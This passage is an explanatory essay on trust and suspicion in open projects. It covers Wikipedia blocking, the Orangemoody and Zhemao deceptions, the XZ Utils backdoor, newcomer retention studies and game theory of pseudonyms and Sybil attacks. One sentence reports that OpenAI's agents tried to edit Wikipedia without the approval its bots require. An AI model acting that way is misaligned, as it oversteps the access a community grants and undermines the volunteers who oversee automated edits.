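Wikipedia publishes a log of nearly every administrative action, including blocks. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a longtime Wikipedia volunteer, analysed this log in *The block log* (2025) and described the results in a July 2026 Techdirt article, *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*. The study covered all 20 million blocks (not bans, despite the article's title) on the English Wikipedia over two decades, and examined how often administrators blocked, for how long and for what stated reason.

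The figure of twenty million blocks overstates the number of offenders. It has risen sharply in recent years because administrators use bots to block proxies, services that hide where a user is connecting from. One of these bots, ST47ProxyBot, has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history. The bots block proxies in advance, so some of the addresses may never have been used for vandalism. The blocks can also shut out honest people who connect through a proxy.

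McGrady excluded proxy blocks to study how administrators treated people. In the early years most of the remaining blocks were for vandalism, but that share has since fallen to about a quarter. Blocks for promotional editing and sockpuppetry have increased, which McGrady connects with Wikipedia's growing value as a target for influence. Vandalism may not have declined, since filters and bots could be dealing with more of it before anyone needs to block the vandal. A publicist with several accounts is harder to recognise than a vandal, and an administrator may have to compare weeks of edits before deciding that the accounts belong to the same person.

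Administrators also give general reasons such as "disruption" more often than they used to. Unlike "vandalism", "disruption" doesn't imply that anybody meant harm, but it gives the blocked person less idea of what to do differently. McGrady attributes the change partly to a menu of ready-made reasons and, more tentatively, partly to a workforce under strain. Blocks have also become longer on average.

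As a result, Wikipedia may lose some contributors who could have improved. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) studied what people do after a block expires and distinguish those who reform, reoffend or leave. According to McGrady, research on blocked users shows that people who find a penalty vague or unfair are more likely to leave or persist than to reform. Newcomers often won't know exactly what "disruption" refers to, even if an experienced editor might.

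The people who protect Wikipedia are probably under strain. The English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010, while the number of articles grew from one million in 2006 to more than seven million in 2025. It had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has slightly more than 800, some of them inactive. For many years the most active tenth of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. Their share fell to 37% in 2024, but largely because one prolific administrator's activity changed, so the drop is poor evidence that the others were sharing the work more evenly. MeatballWiki's contributors had warned against depending on so few people. They thought that soft security fails when only a few people defend the community, because those they confront no longer believe that the defenders speak for everyone else.

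### The conditions that keep the loss small

Editors can only restore a good version of a page if the site has kept it. MeatballWiki kept old versions for just two weeks, partly so that people could forget regrettable arguments. Wikipedia's history is permanent and public, so editors can repair damage months later. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction of the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a claim that Baldwin was a college student and frequent liar. Somebody deleted the false text the next day but forgot to restore the introduction, and nobody fully repaired the article until February 2006. The history also lets editors check whether an account that damaged one page has damaged others.

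The people who notice damage have to be able to undo it easily, and some actions are hard to undo. On many early wikis, deleting a page also destroyed its history. MeatballWiki therefore delayed deletions, carrying them out only if nobody objected for two weeks. Wikipedia lets only administrators delete pages, and administrators can also restore them. Both sites give people more freedom where others can easily correct their mistakes.

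Enough people must also be watching the right pages. Readers can't replace editors, as the empty "Message" article shows. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggested ensuring that every article was on a minimum number of watchlists and that several people looked at each edit within seconds. They estimated that checking every edit once would take 28,000 reviewers an average of five minutes a day each. That would be little work per person, but most of Wikipedia's 40,000 regular contributors would have to take part.

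The balance between damage and repair also depends on attackers working at roughly human speed. According to MeatballWiki, many wikis limit how quickly one person can change a large number of pages, and Wikipedia requires bots to get approval. An unapproved program that made one edit a second would make 86,400 in a day, and people would need 720 hours to check them at 30 seconds each. Editors could revert them all quickly if they came from one account, but not if the program spread its edits over thousands of accounts and mixed useful changes with harmful ones. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents have already tried to edit Wikipedia without the approval its bots need.

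Finally, reverting an edit can only undo harm that stays on the page. It restores the text, but it doesn't help a reader who has already believed a false claim or someone who has read a threat against them. MeatballWiki contributors recognised that the emotional harm from damage may be irreversible, and that long fights over a page can leave people ready to quit. A study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarised in infoDOCKET's *Content and Conduct* (2019), found that Wikipedia quickly removed the vast majority of harmful content. Removal was faster and more effective in articles than on discussion pages, where editors talk to one another and abuse is most likely to reach its target.

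### Where Wikipedia drops the default

When these conditions fail, Wikipedia restricts people before they have done anything wrong. For example, it blocks proxies in advance and protects pages. Semi-protection, the lighter form of page protection, limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. Articles on some bitterly disputed subjects require 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators protect a page when they decide that too many of the newcomers to it are bad actors, or that cleaning up after them takes too much work, without deciding that any particular newcomer is a bad actor.

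These requirements, like a small trial deal, do little to stop patient bad actors. MeatballWiki's contributors discussed a similar rule at Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that prepares old books for publication online, where people had to check 50 pages before joining the second round of proofreading. One contributor objected that somebody with a grudge could proofread 50 pages flawlessly and then start inserting subtle errors. Somebody could likewise make 500 harmless edits on Wikipedia before starting to do damage, although the time this takes will put off anyone without a strong motive.

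Biographies of living people get stricter treatment because a false accusation can damage someone's job or safety before anybody reverts it. On most articles, editors may leave a doubtful but harmless statement in place while they look for a source. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, they should remove contentious claims that lack good sources immediately, without waiting for discussion, and anyone who wants to restore a claim has to justify it. If a newcomer deletes, without explanation, an unsourced allegation that a named manager at a chemical company took bribes, experienced editors should leave it out. They can still presume that the person who added the allegation meant well.

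## What have misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion cost?

Misplaced trust has let a small number of elaborate deceptions into open projects, and some lasted for years. Because of misplaced suspicion, these projects have also lost well-meaning newcomers, probably in large numbers, who left after others rejected their early work. The two losses are hard to compare because people can count the false articles once they discover a hoax, but they can't count the articles that discouraged newcomers would have written.

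### The Orangemoody accounts

In August 2015, administrators blocked 381 accounts on the English Wikipedia for secretly editing for money. Wikipedians called the operation Orangemoody, after the first account they uncovered. According to Slate (2015), investigators started work in early July and found activity going back to April, although they suspected it had begun earlier.

The people behind the accounts searched for drafts that Wikipedia's reviewers had declined and articles that administrators had deleted. They offered to get the material published for a fee, then asked for a monthly payment to maintain and defend it, which was $30 in at least one case. Some of them posed as administrators, and they may have been involved in some of the deletions. *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, mentions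 a holiday company, an online toy shop and a jewellery designer among those affected.

According to Slate, the accounts' operators made small, acceptable changes until the software gave them "autoconfirmed" status, which normally takes only four days and ten edits. Any one of the accounts could have passed for a newcomer interested in writing about companies. Investigators compared the accounts and concluded from the similarity of their edits that a single coordinated group was responsible. Editors then deleted more than 200 articles that the accounts had created.

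This took the volunteers about two months. According to The Signpost, staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, took an active part. In 2013 they had only monitored a similar investigation into Wiki-PR, a firm that had used about 250 accounts.

Orangemoody also depended on Wikipedia turning people away. Andrew Lih, who has written a history of Wikipedia, told Lauren C. Williams for *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam* (2015) that the group sought out new users whose articles had been rejected, whereas Wiki-PR, as far as he knew, had waited for clients to approach it. A newcomer whose article has just been rejected, and who doesn't understand why, is a good prospect for somebody who claims to know how the system works. Better explanations from reviewers might have made these newcomers harder to persuade, though they would not have stopped the fraud.

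### Ten years of invented history

In June 2022 a Chinese novelist who writes as Yifan published evidence that a Chinese Wikipedia contributor known as Zhemao had been inventing Russian history for about a decade. Zhemao had written several million words, created 206 articles and added to hundreds of others, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*.

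Yifan was looking for ideas when he read about a great silver mine at Kashin that never existed. Supposedly, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked there, and two Slavic states had fought over it on and off from 1305 to 1485. The town and the rivalry between the states were real. Yifan grew suspicious when he found that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same events were shorter or missing. A footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century. He asked Russian speakers to check other references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist.

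Other editors had seen many reasons to trust Zhemao. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and a Russian husband. She used at least four accounts to vouch for herself, posing on one as a doctoral student in the same field. Editors had given her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people "featured" status, Wikipedia's highest mark of quality, and others had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. A veteran editor gave her an award in early 2022, a few months before Yifan's post.

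Editors usually checked that an article had sources and that its author had not obviously copied it, but they seldom checked whether an obscure Russian book supported a particular sentence. Few people on the Chinese Wikipedia could read the sources, and Zhemao's apparent expertise made checking seem unnecessary. Assume good faith (AGF) did not require editors to skip that check.

In an apology, Zhemao described herself as a housewife with a high-school education. She said she could not read Russian fluently, so she had filled gaps in machine translations from her imagination, then invented more to support what she had already written. If this is true, she may have begun with no wish to harm anyone, although using several accounts to support her own claims is hard to reconcile with good faith. Her footnotes were much more useful evidence than her motives, since an editor who correctly judged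 that she loved the subject would still have been wrong about the mine.

Editors had deleted most of the false articles by 17 June 2022 but were still reviewing her other edits a month later. An official notice on the site warned that some affected articles might remain and that the false information could have spread to other platforms. Wikipedia's permanent page history is of limited help when nobody knows which of a trusted contributor's many edits are false.

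### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free package for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system depend on it. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby, deciding which changes to accept. Over the next two and a half years, somebody using the name Jia Tan became his co-maintainer and planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

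Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how Tan won that position. Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021, then others that look fine in retrospect. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress. Kumar first complained that one of Tan's changes was stuck, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project. Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin pass the project on to someone else.

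Cox thinks these critics were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Tan could add code directly by the end of December 2022 and first published a release of the software in March 2023. As co-maintainer, Tan no longer needed approval for new code (The Intercept, 2024).

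In February 2024, Tan hid the backdoor in the software's test files. Such files often contain deliberately scrambled data, so reviewers had little reason to read them closely. An altered script in the published package then built the hidden code into the library. On affected systems, an attacker with the secret key could run commands remotely without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, were using too much processing power. He reported it privately on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first malicious release, and publicly the next day. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not yet their main releases. Distributors quickly returned to older versions of the package. In August 2025, security researchers still found the backdoor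 in at least 35 ready-made software images on a public site. Debian's developers said the images they maintained were old builds kept for historical purposes.

Freund's discovery kept the damage small, but the computer scientist Alex Stamos said the backdoor could have given its creators access to hundreds of millions of computers. Distributors can replace a bad version of a library almost as easily as an editor reverts a bad paragraph, but they can't take back information that an intruder has already copied. That April, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which both support open-source software, warned that strangers had made similar approaches to JavaScript projects. The foundations advised maintainers to be wary of newcomers who were friendly but unusually persistent in seeking control.

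### Why a good record can mislead

People are usually right to give a good record some weight. Someone who only wants to post insults is unlikely to spend two years fixing code first, so a history of useful work rules out most vandals. But an attacker can also make useful changes early on, as Tan did, to build the record needed to do more serious harm later.

An invented example shows how far a contributor's record can help in judging whether they mean well. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join a project, of whom 950 mean well, 49 are impulsive vandals and one is a patient attacker. After two years, all the vandals have gone, but so have nine-tenths of the well-meaning people, because most volunteers drift away. With 95 well-meaning contributors and the attacker left, the chance that a contributor means well has risen from 95% to about 99%.

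Odds of 95 to 1 that a contributor has good intentions are enough for most purposes. But the contributor may by now have much more power, which would raise the possible loss. If trust gains 10 and a betrayal loses 5,000, the odds must be better than 500 to 1 to justify trust. It would therefore be reasonable to let any of these people suggest changes, but not publish software alone.

Misplaced suspicion can also make misplaced trust more dangerous. If a hostile atmosphere in the same example drives away half of the remaining well-meaning contributors, the odds fall to 47.5 to 1 without any new attackers joining. The project also has fewer people to check one another's work. XZ Utils had too few people, though there is no sign that Collin caused this by treating newcomers badly. If the project had had several active maintainers, he would have needed Tan's help less and had more colleagues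 to read Tan's code.

Promoters on Wikipedia build editing records too. The Signpost (2025) traced a group of accounts that had spent years promoting the artist David Woodard. One of them, Judgtastic, was opened in August 2015 and created an article the following April about a fictional machine Woodard had devised. The account later edited articles on various unrelated subjects and often inserted Woodard's name into others. At a glance, its contributions would have looked like an ordinary volunteer's scattered interests.

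Some of these operations were discovered only by luck. *Paid editing with political connections* (Smallbones, 2020) investigated a firm that had used twelve sockpuppets and probably would have gone unnoticed if not for two small editing mistakes. Yifan found the Kashin mine while browsing, and Freund made his discovery while looking into a performance problem. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many patient bad actors there are, because the most careful ones may still be in good standing.

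### What happened to newcomers who meant well

By the early 2010s, the number of active Wikipedia editors had been falling for years, and earlier research pointed to newcomers leaving sooner. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) examined whether newcomers had got worse or the community had become less welcoming.

The researchers needed a way to judge newcomers' good faith that did not depend on how other editors had reacted at the time. People reviewed the first editing sessions of a sample of newcomers and sorted the newcomers into four groups. Vandals meant to cause harm, and "bad-faith" newcomers were not trying to be useful. "Good-faith" newcomers were trying to contribute but falling short, while "golden" newcomers did useful work from the start. The researchers counted the good-faith and golden groups as desirable.

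Governance Across Borders (2013), a research blog, reports in its summary of the study that the share of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006. But other editors were reverting a growing proportion of them in their first session. Rejection of good-faith newcomers rose in step with rejection in general, so editors had become stricter with everyone, not just with these newcomers.

Halfaker and colleagues concluded that this strictness, and the software editors used to reject contributions, had helped reduce the number of newcomers who stayed. Patrolling programs let a volunteer undo an edit and send a standard warning with very little effort. This is useful against vandals, but it also removes most occasions for an editor to ask the newcomer what they were trying to do.

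New articles were especially risky for beginners. Administrators typically deleted unsuitable ones within 30 minutes, even if the author was still working on them. As of 2011, 22% of all deletions were for failing to indicate why the subject was important, a requirement that a first-time author could easily not know about.

The study also found that Wikipedia's written rules had become harder to change, particularly for newer editors. These editors had the most reason to object to how the site treated beginners.

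The good-faith group's work fell short by definition, and in many cases an experienced editor was probably right to undo it, as AGF allows. But the newcomer sees only that their work is gone and a standard message has appeared, and may reasonably conclude that someone took them for a vandal. The study measures rejection much better than suspicion, but Wikipedia loses about as much whichever one makes the newcomer leave.

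Its evidence about causes is less certain. Newcomers whose work was reverted may have been less committed, or less suited to writing an encyclopedia, and might have left anyway. The judges could also have been fooled, since a publicist who began with ten helpful edits would presumably have counted as golden. The decline has not ended the project. According to The Signpost, up to about 35,000 people a month were still active on the English Wikipedia in 2015.

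### The same pattern on other wikis

Other wikis have also grown stricter with newcomers. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Is English Wikipedia’s ‘rise and decline’ typical?*, repeated most of the Wikipedia analysis on more than 700 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, whose sites are mostly about games, television and other entertainment. The average wiki grew, levelled off and declined several years later. Over time, other editors reverted newcomers more often, and newcomers became less likely to keep editing. The two trends were related, as on Wikipedia.

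Hundreds of fan sites are unlikely to have all had patrolling software as elaborate as Wikipedia's, so the software can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made matters worse on Wikipedia. Like the original study, the replication observed communities without assigning newcomers to different treatment, so it is better evidence that the pattern is common than that reverts cause people to leave.

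In successful projects, new content begins to decline after five to seven years while readership continues to rise, according to University of Washington (2025), an account of research by Benjamin Mako Hill's group. Hill, who co-wrote the replication, found that attempts to contribute also continue to rise, but getting a contribution accepted becomes harder. He rejects the alternative explanation that a mature site has less left to do.

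In a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Hill argued that becoming less open may be a rational response to the changing problems of running a shared resource. As a wiki becomes popular, it attracts publicists and vandals, and its volunteers have far more work to lose than when it had ten pages and no readers. Some extra caution therefore makes sense, but it is very unlikely that hundreds of communities each became exactly as cautious as they needed to be.

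### What a friendlier welcome achieved

The best evidence that newcomers' treatment affects whether they stay comes from the Teahouse, a forum that Wikipedians opened in 2012, where experienced volunteers answer beginners' questions. In a controlled experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Morgan and Aaron Halfaker compared newcomers who were invited to the Teahouse with newcomers who were not. They included all the invited newcomers, even those who never visited, because people who seek help are probably keener to begin with.

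Invited newcomers were more likely to keep editing, whether they had already edited a little or a lot, and the difference appeared over both shorter and longer periods. Sending an invitation takes almost no effort, and small improvements can matter when so few newcomers stay. If 10 out of every 1,000 newcomers would normally become long-term contributors and invitations persuaded two more, the community would gain a fifth more long-term contributors.

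The experiment did not test AGF directly. It did not change how patrollers treated newcomers' edits, and the invitation offered newcomers help, a human contact and a sign that someone wanted them there, any of which could have led more of them to stay. But the result weakens the theory that newcomers who leave would have left anyway, and it suggests that a site can keep more of them without accepting worse articles.

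### Complaints about how editors use the norm

Some editors cite Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline to silence criticism, as when people answered a request to check a citation with "assume good faith". The guideline's defenders can fairly reply that this is a misuse, because it expressly permits criticism. It also warns editors to be careful about "citing this principle too aggressively", since they can be mistaken in thinking that somebody has assumed bad faith. That warning is unlikely to restrain people who cite the guideline to avoid answering. A critic who gets this response can ask again without mentioning motives, for example by asking which page of the book describes the silver mine.

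A more serious objection is that AGF burdens the targets of harassment. The guideline advises people to stay civil even when bad faith is evident, and it puts the burden of proof on the accuser. Someone who receives a stream of unpleasant messages must therefore stay calm while gathering evidence against the sender. This is hardest when the harasser is careful, because each message may look innocent until someone reads many of them together.

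An editor targeted by another can report what that person did without proving why. According to the guideline, administrators and other experienced editors will usually be glad to help, but only if somebody first shows them clear and specific evidence, and that work falls back on the target. It would be fairer for another volunteer to collect the evidence. Editors could then keep presuming good faith in the accused without making the accuser do all the work.

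"Our social policies are not a suicide pact", an essay that the guideline lists, argues that rules of courtesy exist to help people build an encyclopedia, so nobody has to let a destructive editor continue for the sake of politeness. This is a good answer to anyone who reads AGF as a duty to tolerate damage. It is less useful when editors disagree about who is being destructive, and an impatient editor could just as easily invoke it against a clumsy beginner.

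Editors may also apply the norm unequally. The guideline calls for particular patience with newcomers, yet research on retention suggests that newcomers increasingly met with rejection, while editors gave Zhemao the benefit of the doubt because of her false credentials and long record. Some inequality is justified because experienced contributors have shown more evidence of their skill, but their sources still need checking, and a beginner's mistakes are weak evidence of malice. Researchers have also linked the loss of editors to Wikipedia's failure to recruit outside its traditional demographic, as seen in its persistent gender gap. That gap could have several other causes, so it does not by itself show that editors withhold good faith from women.

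### Where each mistake is most common

In the documented cases, the most damaging misplaced trust went to people who already had standing and whose work was hard to check. Zhemao used sources that few of her colleagues could read, and Tan used test files that nobody expected to understand. Both also used extra identities to make their support look independent. Orangemoody is a partial exception because it relied on many accounts with thin records. Even so, its operators understood which signs of legitimacy Wikipedia editors looked for and produced them with little effort.

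Misplaced suspicion falls mainly on people in their first session. Trusting them is least risky, because their work is public, easy to check and easy to undo. Yet open projects have sometimes been strict with these beginners while paying little attention to insiders who could do a great deal of harm.

Most long-serving volunteers are honest, and treating them all as suspects would drive some of them away. A project can instead require a second person to approve sensitive changes, whoever wrote them, and spot-check sources from all authors, including respected ones. Neither measure requires judging anyone's motives. Both need more reviewers, though, and a project that drives away its newcomers will have trouble finding them.

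## Does cooperating first still work when a stranger can change names?

Cooperating first can benefit even selfish strangers, as long as they are likely to meet again and can recognise each other. If strangers can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one, a community has to treat newcomers worse than established members, because otherwise cheating would have no consequences. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough estimate of how much worse. The problem is more severe for AI agents because their owners can replace their names, memories and instructions at will.

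### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Imagine two AI agents from different companies that swap data once a day. Each can cooperate by sending accurate data, which takes work, or defect by sending junk. They send at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Game theorists often use these points:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the other |
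| **Agent defects** | 5 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single swap, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. This is the prisoner's dilemma, because if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The earlier threshold for trusting a stranger was based on the stranger having fixed intentions, but here even an agent with no wish to do harm has a reason to cheat.

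When agents meet repeatedly, their incentives change because each can respond to what the other did before. Under a strategy called tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first meeting and then copies the other player's last move. The player assumes good faith once, then responds only to conduct. If the other player returns to cooperating, the tit-for-tat player does too, without demanding an explanation.

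The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies in the late 1970s by collecting computer programs from researchers and playing them all against one another. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, tit for tat was the simplest program in the first tournament and won it, then won again in a second with 63 entries. Axelrod worked out that a more patient program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Other entrants had written programs that defected every other time, which never provoked it. How well patience works depends on who else is playing and whether they know about it.

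### How likely must another meeting be?

Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the two players will meet again. Someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player gets 3 every time, for an expected total of

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Someone who always defects gets 5 in the first meeting and 1 in every later one, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2.

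It is more tempting to defect and cooperate by turns. The cheat gets 5, then cooperates and accepts 0 while the other player retaliates. That restores the other player's cooperation in time for the next 5. The total is

5 + 5w² + 5w⁴ + … = 5/(1 − w²).

Because 1 − w² equals (1 − w)(1 + w), steady cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, which means that w must be at least 2/3. Longer patterns don't need to be checked because a tit-for-tat player looks back only one move, so if any pattern beats steady cooperation, one of these two does. With these payoffs, Axelrod's condition is therefore at least a 2/3 chance of meeting again. At a 2/3 chance, a relationship lasts three meetings on average.

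In longer relationships, a player risks very little by presuming good faith once. If w is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector averages 9 points, compared with 10 for always defecting. Against another tit-for-tat player, cooperating averages 30 points and always defecting averages 14. The presumption therefore loses 1 point when it is wrong and gains 16 when it is right. If every stranger either plays tit for tat or always defects, presuming good faith gives a higher average score when more than one in 17 plays tit for tat.

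Tit for tat gives a selfish player a reason to behave well only if the gain from cheating is modest. A cheat loses 3 points from a single retaliation, which would not deter someone who could gain 50 from one betrayal. The attacker who spent over two years doing useful work on XZ Utils was seeking a similarly large gain.

### What one misread move does

Suppose agents A and B both play tit for tat, and a transmission fault makes A's accurate data look like junk to B.

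| Meeting | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

Each agent is now answering the other's last retaliation, so they will keep taking turns defecting until another error interrupts them. That error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If errors in the two directions are equally common, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. Their average is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points, which is what they would get by tossing coins and a quarter less than the 3 they would get without errors.

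The result can be worse if nearly all the errors turn cooperation into defection. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) shows that the average then falls towards 1, however rare the errors are. Strangers who communicate by text probably do make mostly this kind of error, because people tend to blame others' mistakes on their character.

### Forgiving one defection in three

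The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this problem in a computer experiment published in 1992. They described each strategy by two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates and the chance after the other player defects. They chose 99 strategies at random and added one that was almost exactly tit for tat. All 100 began with equal shares of a population, and strategies that scored well grew at the expense of the rest.

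At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed certain to take over. Once it had nearly wiped out the players it could exploit, the near-tit-for-tat players began to spread, because they still did well with one another. A more forgiving strategy, generous tit for tat, eventually displaced them. Its players always cooperate after cooperation, and also after about one defection in three. Sigmund told Discover that the strict retaliators worked like a police force that made cooperation possible and then died out. When he and Nowak left the retaliators out, the defectors won.

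A player can forgive at most one in three defections, on average, without making it profitable to cheat. Let q be the chance of forgiving a defection, and suppose that the players are almost sure to keep meeting. A player who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. With probability 1 − q, the other player retaliates, and the cheat, who has gone back to cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating does not pay if 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3. Deterring constant defection only requires q to be at most 1/2. The Swedish scientist Per Molander had already found the one-third limit in the early 1980s. The forgiveness has to be unpredictable, because a player who knew which defections would be forgiven could cheat only on those occasions.

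Players can forgive less when they are less likely to meet again. If the chance of another meeting is w, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3w(1 − q). When w is 0.9, a player can forgive only about a quarter of defections, and when w is 2/3, a player can forgive none.

Generous tit for tat isn't the best strategy in every population. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) later reported a successful rule: players repeat their last move if it went well and change it if it went badly. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next meeting and then cooperate again. But against a constant defector, such a player cooperates every other time and is exploited each time it does.

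### Why newcomers pay when names are free

All these strategies depend on recognising the other player. Someone who cheats under a cheap pseudonym, an online identity that is easy to replace, can come back as a stranger. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out and expelled her, she turned up in other groups with new stories.

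Friedman and Resnick modelled a large community with a public record of what each name has done. In every period, members meet in random pairs and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some then leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. A player therefore always scores 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, and 2 points less if the other player defects than if they cooperate.

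If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, except those who cheated in the previous period. A member who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating brings no net gain as long as at least half the members stay from one period to the next.

If people can easily change names, cheats also receive the cooperation offered to newcomers. They can defect for the extra point, then open a new account with a clean record, so the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

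The community could punish everyone instead. If all members permanently stopped cooperating after any defection, cheaters couldn't escape punishment by changing names, and newcomers could still be welcome until somebody cheated. But one malicious member, or an honest one who made a mistake, would end cooperation for everybody. Making the punishment temporary doesn't solve this, because in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

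The community's remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," newcomers cooperate with established members, who often defect in return. A newcomer who accepts this gets normal treatment from the next period on. A cheat who changes names has to go through the newcomer stage again.

Suppose a tenth of the members leave in each period. A cheat who takes a new name has a 0.9 chance of still being there in the next period. There is then roughly a 0.9 chance of meeting an established member and losing 2 points, and a 0.1 chance of meeting another newcomer and losing the 1 point that an established member could have taken. If established members always collected dues, the expected loss would be

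0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71.

Cheating gains only 1 point, so collecting dues about 58% of the time is enough to deter it. The average member then earns about 0.95 per period instead of 1. With more turnover, the average falls to about 0.82 as the share of members leaving approaches 30%, the most the proof covers.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Established members must expect to earn noticeably more than newcomers, or somebody will gain by cheating and coming back under a new name. Transferring points from newcomers to established members is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Small trial deals also discourage cheating, but both sides give up some of what they could have gained.

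Real dues are usually milder than the ones in the model. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once, and newcomers to online trading of collectable cards had to post their cards first. Wikipedia's waiting periods for new accounts are similar. Harsh messages are a poor form of dues, because a returning vandal probably minds them less than a beginner does. Wikipedia can also keep its dues low, because quick reverts leave most vandals with little to gain.

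### One certified name per person

An entry fee for each name would let members trust newcomers immediately, but the right fee depends on how much money a person has. Suppose rich members mind losing a dollar a hundredth as much as poor members do. A fee large enough to feel like losing 1 point to a rich member would feel like losing 100 points to a poor one. If a tenth of the members leave each period, a membership is worth only about 10 points in total, so the poor would not join.

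Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given community. They compared the procedure to using an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
2. An intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.
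3. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to the community as proof that the pseudonym is their only certified one.

Encryption software can do the same with a blind signature. The intermediary knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym it belongs to. People can still use uncertified names, but other members refuse to cooperate with anyone who does, so choosing a certified name amounts to a promise not to start again under another name. Members can then cooperate with certified newcomers from the first meeting.

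The scheme lets identities be anonymous without making them disposable. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame disposable identities, not anonymity itself, for most failures of accountability online. They propose "pseudonym parties", which people would attend in person to receive one pseudonym each.

Somebody still has to verify that each applicant is a different real person, and an applicant may borrow a friend's identity. The community must also decide how widely a certificate applies. A single name for the whole internet would make a bad record very hard to escape, but it would let anyone connect what a person wrote in a support group for alcoholics with everything else they did online.

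### One party posing as many

Someone who can easily create pseudonyms can also use many of them at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this practice. It distinguishes an entity, an actual participant such as a person or a computer, from an identity, which is only what others see of the entity. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities as if they were independent.

One opponent with 101 accounts can outvote 100 honest members. Reputation scores also fail, because the opponent's accounts can praise one another. The computer scientist Goran Konjevod points out that anyone who can create false identities can also give them false reputations. Zhemao did this on a small scale on the Chinese Wikipedia when she used extra accounts to vouch for her own expertise.

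A community might try to expose false identities by giving each one a task that uses resources, such as a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. Douceur proved that such tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and are tested simultaneously. A party with the computing power of 1,000 ordinary machines can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests take place at different times, even one ordinary machine can pass 1,440 of them in a day.

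Personal recommendations don't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that in a large system without a trusted central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. He did not explain how such an authority could ensure that everyone has only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this takes manual or in-person checks, which can be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

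### What changes for AI agents

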